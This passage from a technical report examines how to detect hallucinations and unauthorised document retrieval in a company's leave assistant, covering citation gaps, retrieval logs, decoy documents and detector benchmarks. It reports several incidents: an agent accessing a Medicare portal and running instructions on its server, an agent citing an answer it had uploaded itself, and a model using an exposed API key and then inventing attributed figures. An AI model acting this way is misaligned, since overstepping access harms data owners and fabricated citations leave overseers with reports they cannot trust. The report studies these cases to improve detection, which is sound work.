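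The obvious remedy is to ask several different models. *GauntletScore* has more than one independent model check each part of a claim. Tamber and colleagues measured the effect of voting on FaithBench, with annotated examples in the prompt. Three judges from different developers scored 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% separately and 80.7% by majority vote, a small gain over the best of the three. With o3-mini added, the vote scored 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini scored alone. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how often a judge repeats the mistake of the model it checks.

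A small trained checker isn't fully independent either. GPT-4 wrote synthetic documents for the original MiniCheck and helped decide which of them no longer supported their claims, so some of GPT-4's misreadings may have become training labels. If the leave assistant ran on GPT-4, the first version of LettuceDetect would be a safer second check in this respect, because it was trained on errors that people had marked.

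## What does a missing citation reveal about unauthorised retrieval?

Comparing an answer with its documents does not show whether the system should have fetched those documents. Suppose the employee who asked about leave over Christmas gets this reply: "The office closes from 22 December to 2 January, and you won't have to use your own leave." The reply has no citation, although the standing instruction requires one for anything that comes from a document. The dates are also too specific for a general remark, so a reviewer might suspect they came from the confidential draft about closing the office.

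When a system has to cite what it retrieves, specific information in an answer without a citation may come from a source the system shouldn't have used. The strength of this evidence depends on how often answers lack citations for other reasons.

### What makes retrieval unauthorised

In the simplest case, retrieval is unauthorised because the asker isn't allowed to read the document. An assistant that serves a whole company can usually open far more documents than any single employee, so the system has to apply the asker's permissions to every search. The asker can also have more rights than the assistant, as when a manager may read her team's sick notes but the company bars the assistant from using them. A document can also be open to everyone but outside the approved collection, like a blog post about leave law that the assistant found on the web. Using the post doesn't harm anyone's privacy,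 but the answer then relies on a source the company hasn't checked.

Permissions can be wrong. If someone saved the Christmas draft in a folder open to all staff, the system had technical permission to fetch it, even though the draft's owner never meant to allow that.

A dispute in Australia was about this difference. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, fetched non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the access unauthorised, but *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that needed no login, so the agent may have had no access control to bypass. However, according to OpenAI's notice to the government, quoted in *Inside OpenAI's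 Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the model also found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and used it to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file.

### Five explanations for an uncited answer

Unauthorised retrieval is only one of the possible reasons why the Christmas answer has no citation.

| Explanation | Where the reviewer would find the dates |
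|---|---|
| The model remembered them from training | In public material, but not in the passages the system fetched |
| The interface dropped the reference | In a permitted passage, with a reference to it in the model's raw output |
| The model didn't credit a permitted source | In a permitted passage, with no reference in the raw output |
| The model invented them | Nowhere, except by coincidence |
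| The system fetched a forbidden document | In that document, which may or may not appear in the retrieval log |

The employee sees the same text in all five cases, so a reviewer needs the log or the documents to tell them apart. The kind of fact in the answer also helps a little. A model may well have learned the legal minimum leave in training, but it is unlikely to have learned this year's closing dates at one company. It is more plausible that the model invented the dates, because many offices close between Christmas and New Year, and a guess could even match the confidential draft by chance.

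An answer that contains citations can still draw on an unauthorised source. It can cite the leave policy for one sentence and take the next from the draft, and a check that looks for a citation anywhere in the answer would pass it. Requiring a citation for every claim catches some of these answers but not all, because the model can also cite the leave policy for the claim from the draft.

### How often ordinary answers lack citations

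*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI search services leave out their sources. It used records from LMArena, a website where people ask two models the same question and compare the answers. The cleaned data contained 13,929 answers to about 7,000 questions from March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 search models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

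For each answer, the team counted the different web pages in the model's search log and subtracted the number that the answer cited. They call the difference the attribution gap. A citation counted only if it pointed to a page in the log, which excluded numbered references that pointed to no page.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
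| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 1,309 | 2,198 | 663 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 1,242 | 817 | 120 |
| Answers with pages in the log but no citation | 67 | 1,381 | 543 |
| The same, as a share of answers with pages in the log | 1.7% | 87.6% | 8.8% |

The last two rows aren't in the paper, but they follow from the others. An answer with no pages in its log can't have a citation that counts, so subtracting those answers from all the answers without such a citation leaves the ones that have pages in their logs but cite none of them.

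Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. In about a third of them it had no pages in its log and presumably answered from memory, but it seldom cited anything even when it had found pages. Sonar's median answer had ten pages in its log and cited five. (The abstract says Sonar cites three to four, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

Raw counts can mislead if one family happens to get different questions from another. Strauss and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that takes account of topic and answer length. It splits the expected gap *G* into the probability that an answer leaves any page uncited and the number of uncited pages when it does:

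$$E[G] = P(G > 0) \times E[G \mid G > 0]$$

For a typical question, Gemini and Sonar each left about three pages uncited.

GPT-4o's gap was close to zero. Strauss and colleagues think this is because OpenAI returns a log of only the pages the answer cites, omitting the others the model read, rather than because GPT-4o cites better. Their evidence is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its log, though they concede that the model may have cited those pages from memory. If they are right, the log can't reveal uncited retrieval, and the 1.7% in the table means very little.

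Across all three families, 1,991 of the 11,750 answers with pages in the log (17%) cited none of those pages. Leaving out sources was ordinary for these products, so a missing citation alone gives little reason to suspect a forbidden source. The study didn't examine whether the models had permission to visit the pages, so it can't show whether unauthorised retrieval goes uncited more often than permitted retrieval. The models are also old now, and searching the open web differs from answering from a few dozen personnel documents.

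The company would have to measure its own rate, preferably by subject. In the study, 33% of answers about software engineering had no citation, compared with 43.6% of answers about education. The company could probably also lower its rate. When two models answered the same question, each extra page one of them opened brought 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the version. Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to how the developers designed the search.

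### From a missing citation to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of unauthorised retrieval, *U*, once a reviewer knows that the citation is missing, *M*:

$$P(U \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(M \mid U)\,P(U) + P(M \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose the leave assistant uses an unauthorised document in one answer in 1,000, and 60% of those answers lack a citation. Suppose also that 30% of all other answers lack one. All three inputs are invented, although 30% happens to be the share of answers without citations in the attribution study. Then

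$$P(U \mid M) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.001}{0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.999} \approx 0.002$$

The missing citation raises the probability of unauthorised retrieval from 0.1% to about 0.2%. In 100,000 answers, the reviewer would get 30,030 alerts, 60 of them real. If 0.5% of ordinary answers lacked a citation instead of 30%, the reviewer would get about 500 false alarms with the same 60 real cases, and the probability would rise to about 10.7%.

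A missing citation multiplies the odds of unauthorised retrieval by the ratio of two rates: how often citations are missing when such retrieval occurs, and how often they are missing when it does not. Rates of 60% and 30% double the odds, while rates of 60% and 0.5% multiply them by 120. If the assistant left out citations as often as Gemini did in the study, the ratio would be below 1, and a missing citation would slightly lower the odds.

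The signal is therefore worth using only where the company strictly enforces citation. Even then, about nine alerts in ten would be false, and the 40 unauthorised answers that have a citation would not be flagged.

The 60% is the least certain of the three inputs. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether missing citations reveal unauthorised retrieval. Such a test would have to plant forbidden documents in a working system, make some searches return them, and compare how often the resulting answers and ordinary answers lack a citation.

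The true figure could easily be lower. If the permission filter fails to block the Christmas draft, the draft enters the prompt in the same form as any other passage, so the model will probably cite it too. The reviewer would then see the draft's title in the answer and discover the breach. A missing citation is more likely when the text arrives by another route, for example when an agent opens a file with a tool that doesn't attach a document number.

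Enforcing citations also affects both rates. If the software sends every uncited answer back until the model adds a citation, answers from forbidden documents will get citations too. If only 5% of those answers still lacked one, the probability that an uncited answer came from a forbidden document would be about 1%, even if just 0.5% of ordinary answers lacked a citation.

### Citations that the model adds afterwards

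Pressure to cite can produce citations unrelated to where an answer came from. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An unreleased agent had to find the names of lakes larger than 5 million square metres and support its answer with a browser citation. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

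Another model used an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. When it still couldn't find them, it made some up and attributed them to a legitimate source. A check for missing citations might well have passed both answers, including the one that followed unauthorised access.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the system also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the statement. A model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite any passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Some systems are designed to write the answer first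 and then run a separate search for something to cite.

To test for post-rationalisation, the team used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took short phrases that the model had cited in its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites the altered passage for it is probably just matching words.

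When the model answered again, its new answer repeated the old phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. Among these, it cited the altered passage for that phrase:

- 12% of the time if the passage was a random one (116 of 936 cases)
- 57% of the time if the model had judged the passage relevant but never cited it
- 55% of the time if the model had already cited the passage for something else.

The abstract overstates this when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% comes from passages that the researchers altered to induce citations, and some passages on the right subject may have supported the phrase anyway. The experiment also covers only one model, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Still, the model cited even some of the random passages, and word matching is the most likely reason.

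The same habit could conceal the use of the Christmas draft. The assistant might take the closing dates from the draft but cite the leave policy, which mentions Christmas closures without giving dates. Checking each claim against the passage it cites would catch this error. But if the personnel department has since published a notice with the same dates, the assistant can cite the notice, and the citation will be correct. Only the log would then show that the system had also fetched the draft.

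Strict enforcement also conflicts with honest citing. Wallat and colleagues say that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, a control from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives similar advice. When an answer comes from the model's general knowledge, the system should make clear that no document citation applies and avoid fabricating one.

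The leave assistant could follow this advice by giving every claim either a citation or a label such as "general knowledge", and the detector could flag only claims with neither. That would keep the rate of flags on ordinary answers low without forcing the model to invent sources. But the model could also put the label on the dates from the draft, so a reviewer should be suspicious when a claim about one company's Christmas plans is labelled "general knowledge".

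### Comparing citations, log and permissions

A stronger check compares three lists for each answer: the documents it cites, those in the retrieval log, and those that both the user and the assistant could access at the time.

| Mismatch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| In the log but not permitted | Unauthorised retrieval, whether or not the answer used the document |
| Cited but not in the log | The model made up or remembered the citation, or the system fetched the document without recording it |
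| In the log and permitted, but not cited | Usually harmless: the model didn't need the document or failed to credit it |

Suppose the Christmas answer cites the leave policy, and the log lists both the leave policy and the draft. The draft isn't on the employee's list of permitted documents, so the system raises an alert. Comparing the log with that list requires no language model or threshold, and it works whatever the answer cites.

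It doesn't show whether the answer used the draft. To find out, the reviewer can remove the draft from the prompt and rerun the question several times. If the dates disappear, they almost certainly came from the draft. Similarly, Wallat and colleagues write that for a citation to be faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it.

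The lists can be wrong. If the check uses the same permission table as the search filter, it will repeat the filter's mistakes, and a confidential draft in an open folder will pass both. A separate list of confidential documents, maintained by their owners, would make the check partly independent of the filter. The company also has to store the permissions that applied when the system answered, since the Coalition for Secure AI's logging list leaves them out.

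The log may also be incomplete. A company that rents a search service could receive a log that lists only the cited pages, as Strauss and colleagues suspect happens with GPT-4o. Comparing citations with that log would almost always show no missing citations. An agent that can browse the web or open files may also read documents without using the retrieval step. Access records from the document store provide a second source, because they don't depend on the assistant's software.

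Finally, the lists have to identify documents in the same way. Strauss and colleagues recommend that every retrieved page keep a stable identifier from search to citation, typically a hash (a short code computed from the page's address). They say that monitoring tools, including Langfuse, can already record this. But the hash stays the same when someone edits the page. FINOS asks for citations that ideally point to the specific version the system used, and for an auditable link between each retrieved passage and the part of the answer based on it.

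FINOS calls its control "detective", meaning that it helps people find problems after they occur, and lists reliance on inappropriate sources among those problems. However, the control doesn't cover access permissions. A system could meet every requirement and still answer from a draft that the user isn't allowed to read, and cite it correctly.

### Decoy documents

The company can also plant decoys, which are fake documents that contain a unique marker and that nobody has a legitimate reason to retrieve. For example, it might put a fake memo about "Project Larkfield" in the confidential folder and set the permissions so that nobody's searches can return it, not even the directors'. If the memo's identifier appears in the retrieval log, the permissions have failed. An answer containing the word "Larkfield" shows that the system has read the memo, even if the log has no record of it.

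A decoy alert is much stronger evidence of unauthorised retrieval than a missing citation because it rules out most innocent explanations. An invented project can't have come from the model's training data, and the model is very unlikely to make up the same name by chance.

The weakness is that decoys detect only the searches that happen to return one. Suppose the confidential folder holds 200 documents, ten of them decoys, and a faulty search fetches five at random. The probability that it fetches at least one decoy is

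$$1 - \frac{190 \times 189 \times 188 \times 187 \times 186}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197 \times 196} \approx 0.23$$

Real searches return the passages most similar to the question, so a fake memo about Christmas closures would come up often when employees ask about Christmas and almost never when they ask about sick pay. The company therefore needs decoys on the subjects that its confidential documents cover and its employees ask about. The model may also leave out the marker when it paraphrases, in which case the company can detect the breach only from the log.

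A decoy's contents should also be harmless. If the filter fails, an employee may read the fake memo in an answer and believe it, so the memo should not contain, for example, dates that people might book flights around.

### How the Medicare access came to light

According to published accounts, OpenAI discovered the Medicare case through records of the agent's activity. The accounts don't mention a missing citation, or anything else about the agent's answer, as the clue. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, had been given the task of researching medical spending and reached the portal on 19 June, Australian time. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full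 public glare* adds that OpenAI found it while reviewing training incidents, after the revelation that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The Australian government learned of the access from OpenAI, which emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff noticed the email the next day during a routine check of an inbox for security tips, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The portal's access records may have contained traces of the agent, but they didn't lead to the discovery. When Martin wrote in late September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders couldn't check what it had done.

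The agent was searching the open web during an evaluation, so the case is an imperfect guide to the leave assistant. But a citation check could have missed the access, because if the agent had cited the Medicare statistics portal in its answer, the citation would have looked like good research.

Activity records have a drawback too, because someone has to examine them. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that AI companies have largely not known in real time what their agents were doing in such incidents. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* puts the cost of OpenAI's review at more than US$500,000 a day. In the review, OpenAI uses AI to search 50 petabytes of data for signs such as unauthorised website access and the use of sensitive credentials. The leave assistant's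 log is tiny in comparison, and its permitted documents are known in advance, so a simple program could check the log against the list of permitted documents after every answer.

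## How far can published detector scores be trusted?

The company with the leave assistant will probably look up detectors' benchmark scores before choosing one. Two published scores are comparable only if they come from the same answers, labels and test conditions, and they usually don't.

### How researchers build a benchmark

The quickest way to get faulty answers for a benchmark is to ask a model to write them. HaluEval, for example, includes answers that ChatGPT was told to make plausible but wrong. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) object in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* that errors written on request may differ from those a model makes by itself. A more natural method is to take questions from an existing collection, let models answer them, and then look for mistakes. Records of real conversations between people and models are the most realistic material,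 but the hardest to label.

The labels can come from human annotators, an LLM judge, or software that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Some teams combine these. According to *LUMINA* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the questions and labelled the answers for the HalluRAG benchmark, and people then verified the labels. Researchers also have to decide whether a label applies to a whole response or to particular words, and whether "I don't know" counts as a fault.

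### RAGTruth

Several of the scores reported for HHEM and LettuceDetect come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It uses 2,965 tasks of three kinds: answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarising a news article. Six models, none of them asked to make mistakes, did every task and produced 17,790 responses.

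Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. Their agreement was 91.8% for whole responses but only 78.8% for marked passages. This may partly explain why detectors score much lower at marking the exact words than at judging whole responses. True statements that the documents don't support count as hallucinations, but they carry an extra label so that researchers can treat them differently.

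The responses in RAGTruth come from six 2023 models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Hallucinations appear in 43.1% of the responses, and the four open models wrote 89% of these. On the question-answering tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated in about 5% of its answers and the smallest Llama 2 model in 52%. A detector could therefore raise its score somewhat just by recognising the style of a small model. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses RAGTruth as a test set.

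The overall scores also depend heavily on the restaurant descriptions, 68.6% of which are faulty. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, had an F1 of 78.3% on them. It caught every faulty description, but only 64.3% of its flags were right, so it seems to have flagged nearly everything. The best detector that Niu and colleagues tested was a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth. Its F1 was 78.7% overall, 88.1% on the descriptions, 59.1% on summaries and 68.2% on questions, which is the relevant score for the company with the leave assistant.

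### Labels from word overlap

Human annotation is expensive, so many researchers have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. If the sequence has *L* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its word-overlap score against a reference answer is below 0.3. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Suppose the reference is "five days". The wrong answer "ten days" shares one word with it and scores 2/4, or 0.5, so it passes as correct. A correct 20-word answer that contains "five days" and also mentions the deadline scores 4/22, or 0.18, and is labeled a hallucination.

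Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors on three collections of questions, using answers from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They computed every AUROC twice, once with overlap labels and once with labels from GPT-4o mini as the judge. The results below are for NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries. The last three detectors listed use the model's hidden states.

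| Detector | Llama, overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |

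For both models, effective rank scores highest with overlap labels and semantic entropy scores highest with the judge's labels. Perplexity on Mistral changes the most. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9%, but they divided by the lower score, and the drop is 31% relative to the original 0.852. On trivia questions with Llama, three of the six detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, so their conclusion that performance falls steeply "across all methods" is wrong.

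Length explains much of the difference. On Mistral's answers, the correlation with answer length is 0.89 for EigenScore and 0.80 for effective rank. Overlap labels depend on length too, since answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 for overlap, whether they were right or wrong. The detectors and the labels therefore agreed partly because both depended on length. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC based on overlap labels from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts stayed the same.

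This led Janiak and colleagues to try length itself as a detector, now with the judge's labels and with five example answers in the prompt. On Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, higher than every detector in the comparison except semantic entropy (0.732). On Llama it had 0.721, and four of the five detectors did better, with perplexity highest at 0.784. Average length beat semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and question collection. Still, any detector that can't clearly beat a word count isn't worth much. (A word count would be no use against the false answer about ten days, which is exactly as long as the true one.)

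The judge's labels contain errors as well. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that deliberately included cases where the two labelling methods disagreed. Each method caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 73.6% of the answers that the judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled as hallucinations were wrong, and only 40.1% of those that the overlap method labelled as hallucinations. Both methods would probably make fewer labelling mistakes on an ordinary sample.

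### How one wrong label can reverse a ranking

Suppose the company tests two detectors on five answers to the question about carrying over leave. The reference answer is again "five days". Detector A scores each answer for lack of support (the scores here are invented), and detector B only counts the words.

| Answer | Truth | Overlap label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can carry over ten days." | Faulty | Faulty (0.25) | 0.95 | 6 |
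| "You can carry over all your unused days." | Faulty | Faulty (0.20) | 0.90 | 8 |
| "You can carry over up to five days of unused leave, as long as you take them by 31 March." | Acceptable | Faulty (0.18) | 0.05 | 20 |
| "Up to five days." | Acceptable | Acceptable (0.67) | 0.08 | 4 |
| "Five days." | Acceptable | Acceptable (1.00) | 0.10 | 2 |

The true labels give two faulty and three acceptable answers, so six pairs. A ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00, and B ranks four correctly, for 0.67. The overlap labels wrongly mark one acceptable answer as faulty, which gives three faulty and two acceptable answers, again six pairs. Now A ranks four correctly and B ranks all six, so the word counter appears to be the perfect detector.

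Random mistakes would have done less damage. Suppose a fraction *a* of the answers labelled faulty are really acceptable, a fraction *b* of those labelled acceptable are really faulty, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then the expected AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.725, and a perfect one would appear to have 0.875. Every AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of detectors stays the same on average. The ranking can become unreliable when labelling mistakes are correlated with something that also affects a detector's scores, as they were with length.

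Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a benchmark that lets researchers study labeling mistakes. It contains answers based on retrieved documents, which are longer than those in any earlier benchmark, and human annotators labeled the answers through a rigorous process. It also includes three sets of deliberately imperfect labels, in which the chance of a mistake depends on the sample. Chen and colleagues found that label noise made detectors perform worse. On this and other benchmarks with retrieved documents, current detectors fell well short of the best possible performance, and a basic LLM judge was competitive with more elaborate methods.

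### The same detectors under the same conditions

Researchers who develop a detector usually choose their own tests. SelfCheckGPT was tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and semantic entropy on short questions answered by Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and some of the tests also used a model with 70 billion parameters. Every detector received the same answers and, if it needed them, the same five extra samples. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels.

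The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth tasks. The models wrote new answers to these tasks, so the scores can't be compared with those Niu and colleagues reported. Like semantic entropy probes, MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA use hidden states.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
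| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| MIND | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| PRISM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The best detector is SAPLMA for one model, PRISM for another and MIND for the two Qwen models. A team that chose PRISM for its score of 0.80 on Llama 3.1 and then switched to Qwen3 of the same size would have a detector that scores 0.60. SAPLMA is the steadiest of the seven, but it is a supervised classifier trained on other answers from the same dataset, and supervised probes often do much worse on unfamiliar material.

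Even careful evaluations can disagree. Li and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on question answering, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Semantic entropy scored higher than perplexity in the earlier study (mean AUROC of 0.760 versus 0.725) but lower in the later one (0.625 versus 0.760). The later study used eight question collections instead of three, including multiple-choice questions, and five samples instead of ten. It also excluded answers such as "I don't know", which the earlier study counted as hallucinations. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

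None of the more than 500 AUROCs in OpenHalDet's main comparison is below 0.50, although dozens are close to it. Detectors with no ability should fall below 0.50 about as often as above it. Perhaps the software reverses a detector's scores when they would give an AUROC below 0.50, which a live service couldn't do without labels. Perplexity and entropy over wordings are different calculations, yet their results match to a hundredth of a percentage point in five places, which looks like a copying error.

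### 72 configurations and 24 questions

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on three kinds of question answered by four open models, for a total of 72 configurations. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. An NLI checker had the highest average AUROC, 0.88. A method that retrieves outside evidence came second with 0.66, and an LLM judge based on Llama 3.3 had only 0.55.

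These averages rest on eight questions of each kind, or 24 in total. The lowest AUROC is 0.0625, or 1/16, which a detector gets when it correctly ranks only one of the 16 pairs formed by four faulty and four acceptable answers. With so few answers, luck can produce impressive scores. A detector that ranked four faulty and four acceptable answers at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect AUROC, so 72 such configurations should produce about one perfect score even if no detector worked.

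The NLI checker's lead is too consistent to be only luck of this kind, since it got a perfect score on the science questions for all four models, but each model was tested on the same eight questions. The significance tests compare 12 configurations per detector, which are far from independent because they share 24 questions. Semantic entropy came last with 0.45, but it was calculated from only two sampled answers, which either agree or disagree, so the score could take only two values. Cherif recommends at least five samples and advises caution about the exact figures.

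### Real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher built their benchmark AuthenHallu from a collection of a million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, left out groups of conversations that mostly involved stories or code, and selected 400 typical ones from the rest. Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination.

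The definition of hallucination was broad enough to include an answer that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it. Three annotators labelled the first half of the conversations and reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.591 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). One person labelled the second half.

The team then asked six open models whether each answer contained a hallucination, without giving them any documents to check against. The false alarm rates below aren't in the paper but follow from its precision and detection figures.

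| Model as detector | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.9% | 62.0% | 7.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 56.9% | 15.8% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% | 54.4% | 18.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.8% | 53.9% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5% | 63.3% | 17.1% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 28.2% | 61.7% |

Four of the six models missed more than half of the hallucinations. Only Qwen3 and Gemma did much better than flagging every answer, which would give an F1 of 48%. Majority votes didn't help. The best combination of three models had an F1 of 62.7%, just below Qwen3 alone, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

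These are old, mostly small models, and a current model with web search would probably do considerably better. But the result is a useful contrast to GPT-4 Turbo, which flagged far too much as a judge on RAGTruth.

### A high AUROC with a poor detection rate

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of faulty outputs at the false alarm rates a company will accept. Suppose the company is choosing between two such detectors for the leave assistant, which gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them faulty. It accepts false alarms on 1% of the 9,900 correct answers, or 99 in total.

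Detector C scores 80 of the faulty answers above every acceptable one and places the other 20 at random among the acceptable ones. Detector D scores every faulty answer above 80% of the acceptable ones, but mixes the faulty answers and the remaining 20% in random order at the top. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, C catches about 80 of the 100 faulty answers, while D catches only five. To flag just 1% of all acceptable answers, the company has to set D's threshold so high that D flags only one in 20 answers in the mixed group at the top, and so only one in 20 of the faulty ones. The extra faults that D would catch at a false alarm rate of 20% raise its AUROC but don't help the company.

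Detectors based on uncertainty may score many correct answers to hard questions as high as wrong ones, because a model's answers to a hard question vary whether or not its final answer is right. A team comparing detectors should therefore ask for each detector's detection rate at a false alarm rate the team can accept.

Small benchmarks can't be used to measure a false alarm rate of 1% reliably. AuthenHallu has 549 acceptable answers, so a 1% rate corresponds to five or six false alarms, and a few wrong labels would change the result substantially. HalluScan has only a handful of acceptable answers per configuration, which is too few to measure a 1% rate at all.

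### Findings that recur and findings that don't

The most consistent finding is that detector rankings depend on the test. They changed with the labels in the word-overlap study, with the model and task in OpenHalDet, and with the type of question in HalluScan. Checking answers against retrieved documents also remains difficult, as Niu and colleagues found in 2024 and Chen and colleagues found again in 2026 with longer documents.

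Models judged their own reliability poorly in both evaluations that tested this. Li and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model how confident it was in its answers, and its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while methods that compare several answers had 0.68 to 0.69. In HalluScan, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.57, though that figure alone is weak evidence.

LLM judges were competitive on TRIVIA+, close to chance in HalluScan, and unreliable in opposite ways on RAGTruth and AuthenHallu. NLI's strong result comes from HalluScan's 24 questions, and an NLI model did much worse on the far larger LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Longer responses contained more hallucinations in both RAGTruth and the word-overlap study, but length has been shown to work as a detector only on short factual questions.

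In OpenHalDet, the highest scores came from detectors that read the model's hidden states, but these detectors did not typically score higher than the others. On the smallest Llama model they averaged 0.659, compared with 0.661 for detectors that see only text and 0.665 for those that use token probabilities. A company that rents its model and can't read the hidden states may therefore lose less detection performance than the highest published scores suggest.

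These findings may not hold for the models that companies now rent. RAGTruth and AuthenHallu contain answers from 2023, and the models that wrote the answers for HalluScan and most of OpenHalDet have at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so their mistakes would be rarer and harder to detect. A few hundred recent answers from the leave assistant, labeled by people who know the leave policy, would be a better guide for the company than a high score on any of these benchmarks.

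## How are alert thresholds set and kept valid?

A company that has labelled some of its system's answers can use them to choose an alert threshold, but it also needs to know how many alerts its reviewers can read and how serious a missed fault would be. It has to check the threshold regularly, because the questions, the documents and the model behind the service all change.

### 100,000 responses a day

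Suppose the company sells its leave assistant to other employers, and the assistant now gives 100,000 responses a day. If 1% are faulty, 1,000 responses a day are faulty and 99,000 are acceptable. The table compares two detectors that each catch 80% of the faulty responses.

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Faults found by reading 500 random alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
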